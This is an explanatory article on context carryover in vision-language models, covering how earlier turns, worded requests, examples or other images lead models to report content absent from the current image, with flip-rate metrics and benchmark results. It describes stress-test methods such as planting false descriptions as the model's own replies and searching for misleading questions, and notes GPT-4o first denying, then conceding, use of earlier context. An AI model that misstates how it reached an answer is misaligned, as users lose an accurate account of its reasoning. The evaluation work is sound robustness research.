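# Context carryover in multimodal models: how earlier prompts and examples lead a model to report things the current image does not show

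## What context carryover is and how a vision-language model reads its context

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that is shown a photograph of three waterlilies. When asked how many there are, it answers three. When asked to "describe the four waterlilies" in the same photograph, it describes four. The first answer shows that the model could count the flowers, so the fourth waterlily came from the wording of the second request.

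Context carryover is an error in which a model reports visual content that comes from other material in its context and is absent from the current image. The context is everything that users and developers have supplied, plus everything the model has already written, before it produces its next word. It includes earlier turns of the conversation, other images, worked examples, the question itself and any part of the answer already written. Researchers usually classify such errors as hallucination, a broad term for output that the input does not support, and they have separate names for several varieties: prompt-induced hallucination, hallucination snowballing, cross-image information leakage and the mirage effect.

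The waterlily answer counts as an error because the request referred to the flowers "in the image" and the model described one that is not there. A text-only model could write about four waterlilies as an exercise in description without making an error.

### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To process an image, it needs vectors for the image too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes the usual procedure. A vision encoder divides the image into a grid of small square patches, lists the pixel values of each patch, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector. Several layers then combine information across the patches, so that the vector for the edge of a petal also reflects the flower around it. A final learned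 projection converts the results into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same size as those the language model uses for words.

The number of visual tokens per image varies from model to model. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to image input for the Claude models, counts one visual token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 1000 by 1000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Google's Gemma 3 uses fewer. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then averages neighbouring patches, leaving 256 visual tokens. Nothing in the conversation can restore detail lost at this stage, and the resulting mistakes are errors of perception, not carryover.

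### One sequence for pictures and words

After this conversion, the model processes the image and text in the same way. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the input as the only difference from a text-only model. The image vectors are placed before or among the word vectors, and the same layers process all of them. The output is still only text, as *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes. Some designs keep the visual tokens outside the text sequence and connect them to the text through additional layers, but the answer still depends on both.

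Attention is the operation that moves information from one position in the sequence to another. For every position $i$ the model computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

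Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The restriction to $j \le i$, known as causal masking, limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. Each attention head performs this computation with its own learned way of forming queries, keys and values, and a model runs many heads in each layer.

The attention weights in a head sum to one, so increasing the weight on one position reduces the weight left for the others. Each weight depends only on how well the key matches the query, not on whether the token came from a photograph or a sentence. An image that takes up most of the sequence is therefore not guaranteed any particular share of the weight, and a single word can outweigh it. Suppose that in some head all 1,296 visual tokens of a picture score zero against the current query, while the word "four" in the request scores 7.2. Since $e^{7.2}$ is about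 1,339, that word receives just over half of the total weight. Real heads are less uniform than this, and a large weight does not necessarily have a large effect on the answer.

Causal masking also limits how text can affect the model's representation of an image. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, point out that when the image comes first in the prompt, adding text after it leaves the representation of the image tokens unchanged. So if the photograph precedes the request, the model represents the waterlilies the same way whether the request says three or four. The false count must arise at later positions, which draw on both the image tokens and the surrounding text. This limit does not apply to models that read their input in both directions, such as T5Gemma 2. When an image arrives mid-conversation, earlier context can affect its representation, because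 its tokens can draw on everything before them, including other images.

### Why old material stays in play

The model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the step. *DEX-AR* (2026), which sets out this process to explain individual outputs, describes the sequence at each step as the visual tokens, the prompt tokens and the answer tokens so far, all of which influence the next choice. The model needs its own earlier words as input to finish a sentence it has begun, but this means that an early mistake also becomes input. Once the model has written "the four waterlilies", the sequence contains the number twice, in the request and in the answer.

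Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, the service keeps no memory between requests, so the developer sends the full conversation history each time. Every earlier reply therefore becomes input again. The guide adds that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves. Experimenters use this to plant a false statement in a conversation and see how the model responds.

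Images persist in the same way. A new picture adds its visual tokens to the sequence without overwriting the old ones. Anthropic presents this as a convenience, because a user can upload two photographs, add more in a later turn, and ask whether the new ones resemble the first two, which don't need to be sent again.

Text from earlier turns can also carry visual information. Guo and colleagues found that the tokens of a question pick up visual information from the image in the early-to-middle layers, and that the model uses this information again for later questions. When the model answers, it can therefore get visual information directly from the image or indirectly from the earlier text. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) tested how much models need the direct path by blocking it during the answer while keeping everything computed before then. Blocking it could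 still reduce accuracy, even after the model had processed the question. However, the models relied less on the image when the context already stated the needed attributes in text. This is efficient when the text is right, but when the text is wrong, it would steer the model away from the visual evidence that could correct the error.

### The answer as a conditional probability

The input can be written as [image; history; question]. The image, $I$, is the current one, the picture that the question is about. The history, $H$, is whatever else came before the question: earlier turns, earlier pictures, worked examples. The question, $Q$, is the latest request in its exact wording. The brackets sort the material by role, and the order in the actual sequence may differ. For an answer $A$ made up of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the model assigns the probability

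$$p(A \mid I, H, Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid I, H, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

This is the standard formula; *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run, gives it with the history and the question merged into one block of text. To the right of the bar, $I$ has no special standing. It is a condition among other conditions. To make the image the authority on what is visible, one would have to add a requirement, for instance that

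$$p(A \mid I, H, Q) = p(A \mid I, H', Q)$$

for any two histories $H$ and $H'$, whenever $Q$ asks only about what $I$ shows. Nothing in the formula or in the attention operation imposes this. Vo makes the general point that any conditioning material placed in the context, whether a prompt, metadata or visual tokens, influences the distribution over the next word. Whatever priority a model gives to the picture it has acquired in training, and there is no reason to expect that priority to be absolute or equal across models.

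The formula does not identify which image is current. When the sequence contains several images, the model has to infer this from their order and the surrounding text. Anthropic advises developers to put a label such as "Image 1:" before each image, which probably helps, but the label also adds a few text tokens that compete for attention.

### The routes of carryover

False content can enter through the history, through the question, or through the part of the answer already written. Experiments have isolated six routes:

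- An earlier statement about the image, true or false, can serve as a premise for later turns; Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, describe models that treat an early false one as fact and build further inferences on it.
- The wording of a request can presuppose something that the picture does not show, as the four waterlilies do.
- Demonstrations, solved examples placed in the prompt before the real question, can pass on the content of their answers, and *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) found that most models it tested performed much the same when the example images were blacked out, which suggests that they learn mainly from the text.
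- Earlier images can lend their contents to the current one: Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, show a model that captions a picture of yellow tulips correctly on its own but chooses "yellow tulips and red roses" once a picture of roses stands beside it.
- The model's own reasoning can outlive the picture it was about, and when Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, replaced the image partway through, models mostly carried on to answers that fitted the old one.
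- Text can imply an image where there is none, and Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that leading commercial models then describe the missing picture in detail.

Asking a model about an image it was never given is a borderline case of context carryover. The context implies that an image exists and usually hints at its subject, but most of the detail the model invents has to come from its training.

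### Neighbouring errors

A perceptual error is a wrong report that the model also makes when it has only the image and a neutral question, such as wrongly counting four waterlilies when simply asked how many there are. A training prior is an expectation learned in training that needs no cue from the context. For example, a model that expects dogs to have four legs might report four legs on a three-legged dog in the first line of a new conversation. Carryover occurs only when the context supplies a cue. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) put the same question to a model alone and inside a misleading conversation to look for false claims that it makes only in the conversation.

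### Why models should use their context anyway

Users usually want the model to draw on the context. A model can't compare the second image with the first if it can use only one of them, so Park and colleagues reject the obvious fix for carryover, which is to process each image separately. Conversation history can matter just as much. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) tested models on a game in which they had to identify the abstract tangram figure a player was describing. Without the history of the game, they did only slightly better than chance, and relevant history improved their accuracy.

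Users want a model to use earlier context selectively. *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an instruction for an assistant that remembers a user's past conversations. The assistant should recognise a familiar subject in a new photograph and use what it remembers about that subject, but if something from the past dialogues does not appear in the new image, it should "ignore it completely". To follow this instruction, the model must decide whether the current image supports each remembered detail.

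Earlier questions can help a model answer later ones, even when every question is about what is visible in the image. Guo and colleagues asked 22 models up to sixteen questions about the same photograph, once separately and once together in a single prompt. In the joint prompt, each model corrected between 15.4% and 29.8% of the mistakes it made when the questions were asked separately. Blocking the earlier questions from attending to the image, while leaving their text in place, lowered accuracy in all 14 models that allowed the test, so part of the benefit came from visual information rather than verbal hints. The joint prompt also turned between 4.7% and 30.8% of correct answers into wrong ones, with weaker models affected most. A model that ignored the earlier questions would avoid these new errors but lose the corrections. The net change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 12 percentage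 points to a gain of 6.3.

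## How to tell carryover from an error of perception

The basic test is to ask the same question about the same image with and without the suspect context. An error that disappears without the context is carryover, and one that remains is a perceptual error or comes from a training prior.

Zhong and colleagues built their experiment on this comparison. One of their pictures shows a small bird on a rock and no tree. In the first condition, the model receives only the picture and the question "Is there a tree in this image?" In the second, the question follows a description that mentions a tree in the background and is presented as the model's own earlier reply. If a model answers no in the first condition and yes in the second, it can recognize that the picture has no tree, and the description probably changed its answer. The full set contains 4,973 items. ChatGPT wrote the false descriptions,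 and three annotators who checked a sample of 400 found few faults.

The experimenter removes different context depending on the route of carryover. For the four waterlilies, the suspect context is the request itself, so the experimenter has to replace it with a neutral question, "How many waterlilies are there?" When the suspect context is in earlier turns, removing them can leave a question such as "What colour is it?" with nothing to refer to. The experimenter then has to name the object, and should use the reworded question both with and without the earlier turns.

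A model's output is usually partly random, so one answer from each condition is weak evidence about any particular error. It is safer to run each condition many times and compare how often the false content appears.

The same comparison works when nobody plants an error. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an automated examiner question models about an image over many turns, either with or without access to the conversation so far. They tracked the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image. Without the history, this share stayed between 21% and 25% after the opening turns. With the history, it began near 26%, rose to between 30% and 32%, then levelled off around 30%. The history therefore raised the share of false objects, but most of them would probably have appeared without it.

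### Flip rate and weak flip rate

To turn the comparison into a measure, Zhong and colleagues count only the questions that a model answers correctly alone. The flip rate is the share of these questions on which the model switches to the planted false answer once the misleading context is present. The weak flip rate is the share on which it switches to any wrong answer. If $C$ is the set of questions answered correctly alone, and $a_i$, $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the model's answer in context, the planted false answer and the right answer to question $i$, then

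$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{|\{i \in C : a_i = f_i\}|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{weak flip rate} = \frac{|\{i \in C : a_i \neq r_i\}|}{|C|}$$

Suppose that a model answers 200 questions, first alone and then after a misleading description. The numbers below are invented.

| Result alone | Planted answer in context | Other wrong answer in context | Right answer in context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 15 | 75 | 150 |
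| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The flip rate is 60/150, or 40%, and the weak flip rate is 75/150, or 50%. The model gives the planted answer 90 times, but 30 of those are on questions it got wrong even without the earlier context, and it may have made some of those errors anyway. Accuracy falls from 75% to 42.5%. This drop slightly understates the number of correct answers lost, because the model also gets ten questions right that it got wrong alone.

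Neither flip rate includes those ten corrections. *Who Flips?* (2026), a study of how text-only models respond to counterarguments, lists the same omission among its limitations. It tests whether wrong arguments make a model abandon a right answer, but not whether right arguments lead it to correct a wrong one. An evaluation that reports only flips would therefore favour a model that ignores its context altogether.

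The size of $C$ also matters. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests whether medical vision-language models abandon correct answers when a user pushes back, reports it beside each rate. Under insistent verbal pressure, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B flipped on 86.5% of the 245 questions (out of 400) that it had first answered correctly (95% confidence interval 81.7% to 90.2%). A weaker model starts with fewer correct answers, probably to easier questions, so two models with the same flip rate may have been tested on quite different questions. To compare forged documents with verbal pressure, the study uses only questions that the model first answered correctly in every condition, so the comparison within each model covers the same questions.

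### Controls for other explanations

A false description makes the conversation longer, and length alone might confuse a model. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested two other histories of similar length, one with an accurate description of the picture and one with an exchange unrelated to its contents. The open-source model LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 71.2% of questions correctly with no earlier conversation, 65.4% after the unrelated exchange, 89.3% after the accurate description and 15.0% after the false one. Length can therefore explain only a small part of the drop after the false description. The model could read the answer in the accurate description, so the 89.3% does not mean that it saw the picture better.

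Even after an irrelevant conversation, LLaVA-1.5 flipped to the designated false answer on 14.9% of the questions it had answered correctly with no prior conversation, although nothing in the conversation suggested that answer. Across the open-source models, this baseline rate ranged from about 2% to 30%. These flips probably occurred because many questions have only two or three plausible answers and the experiment sampled answers at random from the models' probabilities. A model that guesses between yes and no will be right half the time, and if asked again it will flip on half of those correct answers. The flip rate after false descriptions therefore needs to be compared with the baseline. For LLaVA-1.5 it was 78.2%, about 63 percentage points higher.

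When the suspect context includes an earlier image, a model may misread the new image because it is harder, not because of carryover. Showing the new image alone in a fresh conversation tests for this. Shi and colleagues swapped images during a model's reasoning. When models saw the original and replacement images separately, their accuracy on the two differed by only 0.1 to 6.3 points. The swap lowered most models' accuracy by far more, so difficulty cannot explain the drop.

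In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this control to recent commercial models. They made 687 pairs of images in which a small edit changes the right answer to a fixed question, for instance by adding an animal to a scene whose animals the model has to count. They showed the two images either in separate conversations or one after the other in the same conversation. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus answered both questions correctly for 80.2% of pairs in separate conversations and 49.3% in a shared one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed, from 77.1% to 76.6%, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o improved from 23.3% to 31.0%. These figures are comparable because both conditions count all the pairs. Zhu and colleagues also report how often a model repeated its first answer after the edit. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the rate was 6.8% in separate conversations and 39.2% in a shared one. They warn that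 these two percentages have different denominators, so they show that repetition increased but not by exactly how much.

They also tested for instability by making edits of the same size in parts of the image that were irrelevant to the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 2% of these edits, and GPT-5-mini after 40%. For a model as unstable as GPT-5-mini, a changed answer is poor evidence that any particular piece of context caused the change.

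A correct answer to the bare question might also be a guess. If the model inferred from the wording that a kitchen scene probably contains a sink, it had no visual knowledge for the context to override. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the answer given with the image doesn't reveal this, so it compares that answer with the one given to the same question without the image. The problem is common in standard tests. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their benchmark accuracy when they received no images. For 46.1% of the questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. That count is generous, since each question gives five models a chance to guess. The spread across the study's ten subject areas is more informative, with the image adding between 1.2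 and 77.3 points of accuracy. Before computing a flip rate, an experimenter can drop the questions that a model answers correctly without the image, though this also removes some that it would have answered correctly by looking.

The remaining control deals with errors that persist when the context is removed. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures that contradict a learned expectation, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign, along with ordinary pictures of the same objects. They generated both sets with the same image model so that an artificial look could not by itself explain a difference in the results. A model that reports two legs on both peacocks may be recalling how many legs birds have, or it may be bad at counting. To separate these explanations, they added a simpler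 version of each task with abstract shapes, which carry no expectation about the answer.

They then added solved examples of the task to the prompt. With sixteen examples, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, rose by 27.2 points on the contradictory pictures but only 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. This suggests that the model could often see the unusual feature but had defaulted to the expected answer. Examples did not reliably help models count between eight and sixteen plain shapes, where their counting skill was weak. The experiment also shows why the basic test must check whether added context increases or reduces errors. In this case, errors occurred without the examples and became less common with them, which is the reverse of carryover.

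### When the context should count

The basic test shows that context changed an answer, but not that the change was unreasonable. Suppose a user sends several pictures from one street camera, and most show a car. The next picture will probably show a car too, and a sensible observer would use that fact if the picture were unclear.

The following calculation, with constructed numbers, makes this precise. Let the earlier turns favour "car" over "no car" by 4 to 1. The image has its own weight, which is the probability of a picture like this one if there is a car, divided by its probability if there is none. A picture that favours "no car" by 20 to 1 therefore has a weight of 1/20. If the image tells us nothing further about the earlier turns beyond whether a car is present, the two weights multiply:

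$$\frac{P(\text{car} \mid I, H)}{P(\text{no car} \mid I, H)} = \frac{P(\text{car} \mid H)}{P(\text{no car} \mid H)} \times \frac{P(I \mid \text{car})}{P(I \mid \text{no car})}$$

A clear picture of an empty street might have that weight of 1/20. The combined odds of a car are then 4 to 20, a probability of about 17%, so the model should answer no. A heavily blurred picture might favour "no car" by only 1.5 to 1. The odds of a car are then 4 to 1.5, a probability of about 73%, so the model should answer "probably a car". The model should follow the context whenever the image favours the opposite answer by less than 4 to 1.

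The calculation requires the history to be separate evidence from the current picture. Earlier pictures from the same camera are separate, but a model's earlier description of the current picture came from the same pixels, so a model that treats it as further support counts one observation twice. The false description in Zhong and colleagues' experiment was of this kind, so it deserved very little weight against a clear image.

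An informal experiment in 2025 produced something close to the blurred case. A post on the web forum LessWrong about memory persistence within conversation threads describes how a user blurred 30 pictures of cars and asked GPT-4o about them. The user first asked whether the model saw a car, then switched to "What do you see in this image?" because the first question seemed too leading. In the old conversation, GPT-4o named a car however strong the blur was. In a fresh one, it struggled with the same material and once called a staircase a dessert, though in an older conversation it had correctly recognized a staircase with a car. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave more cautious answers that varied less between conversations, even after the user had mentioned cars.

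The post gives no counts, and the old conversation contained the word "car", the earlier pictures and the model's own earlier answers, any of which could have supplied the content. All the pictures did contain cars, so GPT-4o's answers were right and were not carryover errors by the definition used here. Showing it a blurred picture without a car in the same old conversation would have tested whether it would also name a car that wasn't there. When asked, GPT-4o first denied using earlier context and later conceded that it had helped, but neither reply is good evidence of how it reached its answers.

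After a long run of car pictures, "car" was a good guess for one too blurred to make out. But the user had asked what the model saw, so answering "a car" presented the guess as an observation. An accurate reply would have said that the blur hid the contents, but that the picture probably showed a car given the earlier ones. The difference matters most when someone relies on the model to check the picture independently.

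### Where the categories overlap

Weak perception and misleading context often produce an error together, although the basic test assigns each error to one cause. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models an image of a coloured square and a text that named a different colour. They made the image harder to read by shrinking or partly covering the square, and made the text harder by stating the colour indirectly, for example as that of a morpho butterfly's wings. They also measured how uncertain each model was when it had only the image or only the text. All six models followed the text more often as their uncertainty about the image increased relative to their uncertainty about the text. When the two uncertainties were equal, the Qwen models tended to follow the image, while the LLaVA models followed both about equally or tended to follow the text.

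A model can answer correctly without added context even when its visual evidence is weak. If it gives "red" a probability of 55% from the image alone and then switches to "blue" after a false remark, the test counts the error as carryover. Deleting the remark would have prevented the error, but a sharper image might have prevented it too. *Who Flips?* makes a similar point about text-only models, whose flip rates partly reflect how strongly the models favored their first answers. Reporting flip rates separately for confident and unconfident answers is therefore useful. A high rate among the confident answers is stronger evidence that context is overriding something the model could see.

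Training priors can overlap with carryover in the same way. Training already biases a model toward answering that a dog has four legs. If the prompt also falsely says that a three-legged dog has four, the model may give the wrong answer when it would otherwise have narrowly favored the right one.

Grading also introduces errors. Zhong and colleagues score an answer by checking whether it contains the expected word. The reply "blue, not red as I said before" contains both the right answer and the planted one, so it counts as a flip even though the model has corrected the mistake. Refusals count as wrong answers. GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 with image input, refused around 12% of the questions when they were asked alone, which left fewer correct answers that could flip. The gap between its weak flip rate and its flip rate also depended heavily on the form of the answer. When the prompt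 asked for a single word or phrase instead of letting the model answer freely, the weak flip rate fell from 44.0% to 27.7%, while the flip rate rose from 14.3% to 23.3%.

Longer descriptions need a more elaborate grader, and Li and colleagues checked several against human annotators, using 50 images for each of four models. Their own grader converts a model's statements into a network of objects, attributes and relations and compares it with an annotated network for the image. It extracted the statements fairly accurately (210 of 231 were correct), but its scores correlated only weakly with the number of false statements that people had marked (0.22 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation for a grader based on GPT-4 ranged from −0.02 to 0.33. CHAIR, an older measure of the share of mentioned objects that are missing from the image, correlated negatively for three of the four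 models. It checks only whether objects exist, while 35% of the errors the annotators found concerned objects' attributes or relations.

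## Earlier false statements in the conversation

Once a conversation contains a false statement about an image, later questions can lead the model to build on it. In the example of the bird on a rock, the model's first reply mentions a tree that is not there. If the user then asks what kind of tree it is, the answer "an oak" would fit all of the text and contradict only the image. If the model gives that answer, a question about the oak's leaves could lead it to invent more details. The model can make these later errors without misreading the image again. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired user who wants help crossing a street. The model gives the right advice when it is asked only that question, but it tells the user to cross if it has already described the scene falsely.

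Researchers call this process snowballing, a word that implies growth as well as persistence. Jiang and colleagues define it as an expected error that gets larger from one turn to the next. Let $e_t$ be the share of conversations in which the answer at turn $t$ is false, $p$ the chance of a false answer after a true one, and $q$ the chance of a false answer after a false one. If only the latest answer matters, then

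$$e_{t+1} = q\,e_t + p\,(1 - e_t)$$

With invented values of 10% for $p$ and 60% for $q$, a false-answer rate that starts at 10% rises to 15%, then 17.5%, and levels off at 20%. If $q$ is 95%, it levels off at about 67%. Errors spread only when $q$ is larger than $p$, and how far they spread depends heavily on $q$. Users often change the subject, which probably keeps $q$ low in ordinary conversation. In Li and colleagues' tests with an automated examiner, which let conversations run freely, errors rose modestly and soon levelled off. Most snowballing benchmarks instead use questions directly about the false statement, so their results show what happens when a conversation stays on an error, but not how often that happens in normal use.

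### False descriptions presented as the model's own

Zhong and colleagues made their 2024 benchmark, MMHalSnowball, from GQA, an older dataset of photographs with questions about their contents. For most items, ChatGPT wrote a false answer to replace the right one. The researchers used a set of rules to change the image's captions to match the false answer, and ChatGPT turned the changed captions into a fluent description. A final automatic check kept only descriptions that contradicted the right answer and supported the false one. The false detail therefore appears among many true ones, sometimes more than once. One description of a skateboarder mentions his red trousers twice before the user asks what colour they are.

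The false descriptions reduced the accuracy of every open-source model by at least 31 percentage points. CogVLM, one of the most accurate models without the description, fell from 75.17% to 2.63%, a larger drop than LLaVA-1.5 7B's. LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter language model scored 14.74%, about the same as the 7B version. GPT-4V's accuracy fell much less, from 60.49% to 52.00%, and some of its longer answers included a statement that the earlier description was wrong.

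The control with histories of similar length was clearest for CogVLM, which lost only half a point after an unrelated exchange and rose to 93.20% after an accurate description. Zhong and colleagues did not report this control for GPT-4V, so the extra turn itself may have caused some of GPT-4V's smaller loss.

The size of the effect depended on the type of falsehood. LLaVA-1.5 7B flipped on 57% of the questions about relations, such as which side of the picture an object is on, and on roughly 79% of those about attributes or the identity of objects. It flipped on 98.8% of the questions about imagined objects, like the tree behind the bird, and most other open-source models were also close to 100% on these.

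Every question about an imagined object has the form "Is there a tree in this image?", and the right answer is always no. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the high flip rate partly reflects a general tendency to say yes. MiniGPT-4 clearly has this tendency. It answered only 5.7% of these questions correctly without the false description, so its flip rate of 96% covers few questions. LLaVA-1.5 is a better test because it answered 81.7% correctly without the false description. After the description, it answered 1.1% correctly. A bias toward yes may have made LLaVA-1.5 easier to mislead, but it can't explain why the model said no so often before the description appeared.

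The errors in this experiment were not the tested models' own. In a preliminary experiment closer to the natural case, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 to describe images, waited for an error, and asked a follow-up question about it. They also asked the same question separately, outside the conversation. When a model could answer correctly outside the conversation, its answer within the conversation still repeated the earlier error more than 59% of the time. The main experiment used written descriptions instead, because finding real errors for each model would have been slow and would have given every model a different test.

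### Histories that the tested model writes

In *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning*, Park, Qian and colleagues (2024) supplied only an earlier question and let the tested model answer it before asking the test question. In one example from their benchmark, EvalDial, LLaVA correctly names the continent highlighted on a map as Asia when that is the only question. When the user first asks what kind of animals the picture shows, LLaVA answers that they are penguins and then names the continent as Antarctica. The model wrote the false statement itself, but the user's question encouraged it by presupposing that the picture showed animals.

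In another version of the example, the model first says that the dominant colour is light green and then names the continent as Africa. The earlier exchange doesn't mention Africa, so the context disrupted the answer without clearly supplying its content. EvalDial's accuracy figures include both this kind of error and errors whose content comes from the earlier exchange, so they don't measure carryover alone.

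Ordinary earlier questions caused mostly small losses of accuracy in two of the three models. Averaged over three sets of visual questions, a general question such as the one about colour reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 2.5% of its original value and InstructBLIP's by 2.9%. A question unrelated to the image reduced their accuracy by 1.7% and 3.7%, respectively. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell much more, by 18.2% after a general question and 35.1% after an unrelated one.

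The researchers also searched for earlier questions that would mislead the models more. A separate vision-language model wrote questions about the image, while a program repeatedly added random noise to part of that model's prompt. The program kept each change that moved the answer to the final question further from the right one. The resulting questions reduced accuracy by 13.1% for LLaVA-1.5, 7.5% for InstructBLIP and 37.7% for MiniGPT-4. These figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical conversation, because the search favored questions that led to wrong answers. When GPT-4 wrote the misleading questions without a search, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the GQA questions fell only from 55.8% to 54.8%, compared with 49.0% after the search.

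Image caption scores fell more, by up to 59.6% for InstructBLIP, but that model's score also fell by 52.8% after a general question. The score measures how closely a caption resembles captions written by people, so a change in length or style could lower it even if the model invented nothing.

EvalDial also offers a limited test of whether errors grow. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on GQA was 49.0% with one round of the most damaging questions, 48.8% with two and 48.5% with four. Almost all of the loss came with the first round. The search produced each question separately to disrupt the same final answer, so the rounds did not build on one another as they do in the oak example. Repeating the final question up to four times changed accuracy by at most one point, so conversation length again explains little.

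In *VisDiaHalBench*, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) also used the tested model's own answers, but built five-turn conversations around edited images. They edited 5,000 photographs from GQA by removing an object, replacing it or changing its colour. In one conversation, a white frisbee has been made brown. The first question is about the edited object, and the second is about something related. The third and fourth refer to the frisbee as if it were still white, so the correct response is that they have no answer. The fifth turn repeats the first question but shows the original photograph. If the model correctly called the frisbee brown earlier, that answer is false for the photograph it now sees.

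GPT-4V gave exactly the expected answer to the fifth question in 77.16% of cases when the question came alone, and in 46.11% when it came at the end of the conversation. LLaVA fell from 73.02% to 54.29%. The question and the final image were the same in both conditions, so a harder question cannot explain the difference. However, the conversation added both four exchanges and another picture, and Cao and colleagues did not include a conversation of the same length with harmless content. Their result shows that the history as a whole had an effect, but not how much the earlier answer contributed to it.

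One attempt to isolate carryover divided the conversations by whether the first answer was correct. GPT-4V scored 38.35% on the final question after a correct first answer, which would by then be misleading, and 53.04% after an incorrect one. But a model that expects frisbees to be white, whatever the picture shows, would get the first question wrong and the last one right, producing the same pattern without using its history. The gap is therefore compatible with both carryover and a training prior.

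Changing the order of the questions gives more direct evidence of how earlier turns affect unanswerable questions. GPT-4V recognized that the question about the nonexistent object had no answer in 38.72% of cases when it came third and 44.16% when it came first. When this question and its follow-up both moved to the start, the rate for the follow-up rose from 17.83% to 27.44%. The earlier turns made these questions harder, but GPT-4V failed on most of them even without those turns. LLaVA recognized almost no unanswerable questions in either order.

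### Six turns around a false premise

Jiang and colleagues' MM-Snowball (2026) follows an error for longer. It contains 4,992 dialogues of six turns, of which they used 2,000 for testing. To make a dialogue, they used a language model to divide a photograph's contents into small facts about objects, attributes and relations, and then altered a fact, for example by replacing a cheetah with a leopard. Each turn then has a different purpose:

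- Turn 1 asks about something basic, such as what an object is or how many there are.
- Turn 2 asks about finer attributes and spatial relations.
- Turn 3 introduces a false premise, for example by asking why an object that is not in the picture is running.
- Turn 4 refers to the false content with a pronoun such as "it" or "they".
- Turn 5 asks the model to draw a conclusion from the false content.
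- Turn 6 tells the model to look closely at the image again.

At turns 3 to 5, a correct answer has to reject the false premise. GPT-5 graded each answer on whether it had the same meaning as a reference answer. Its judgments had a correlation above 0.85 with those of three human experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
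|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.35 | 31.60 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.95 | 33.30 | 56.95 | 26.70 | 9.35 | 69.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25 | 34.95 | 50.95 | 24.25 | 10.60 | 74.40 |
| GPT-5 | 67.95 | 38.95 | 46.70 | 51.85 | 49.35 | 77.80 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.60 | 37.80 | 69.25 | 63.95 | 62.55 | 78.25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05 | 37.45 | 61.25 | 59.45 | 65.15 | 76.35 |

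Jiang and colleagues compare each model's accuracy at turn 5 with its accuracy at turn 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B lost more than 80% of their original accuracy, GPT-5 lost 27%, Seed-1.6 lost 5%, and Kimi K2.5 lost none.

The comparison assumes that the questions at the two turns would be equally hard without the history, but the results at turn 2 give strong reason to doubt this. Accuracy fell by 19 to 30 points at that turn for all eleven models, before the main false premise appeared at turn 3. Jiang and colleagues interpret the fall as early interference from the conversation. But the questions also change from basic facts to finer details, and harder questions are the simpler explanation for most of the fall. The loss was almost the same for LLaVA-1.5 (30 points) as for GPT-5 (29 points), although these models differ greatly in how well they resist false premises later.

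Difficulty of this kind cannot explain the differences between models at turn 5. On the same set of dialogues, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B were five points apart at turn 1 but 56 points apart at turn 5. The weaker performance must involve more than image recognition, and the obvious candidate is a tendency to accept false premises.

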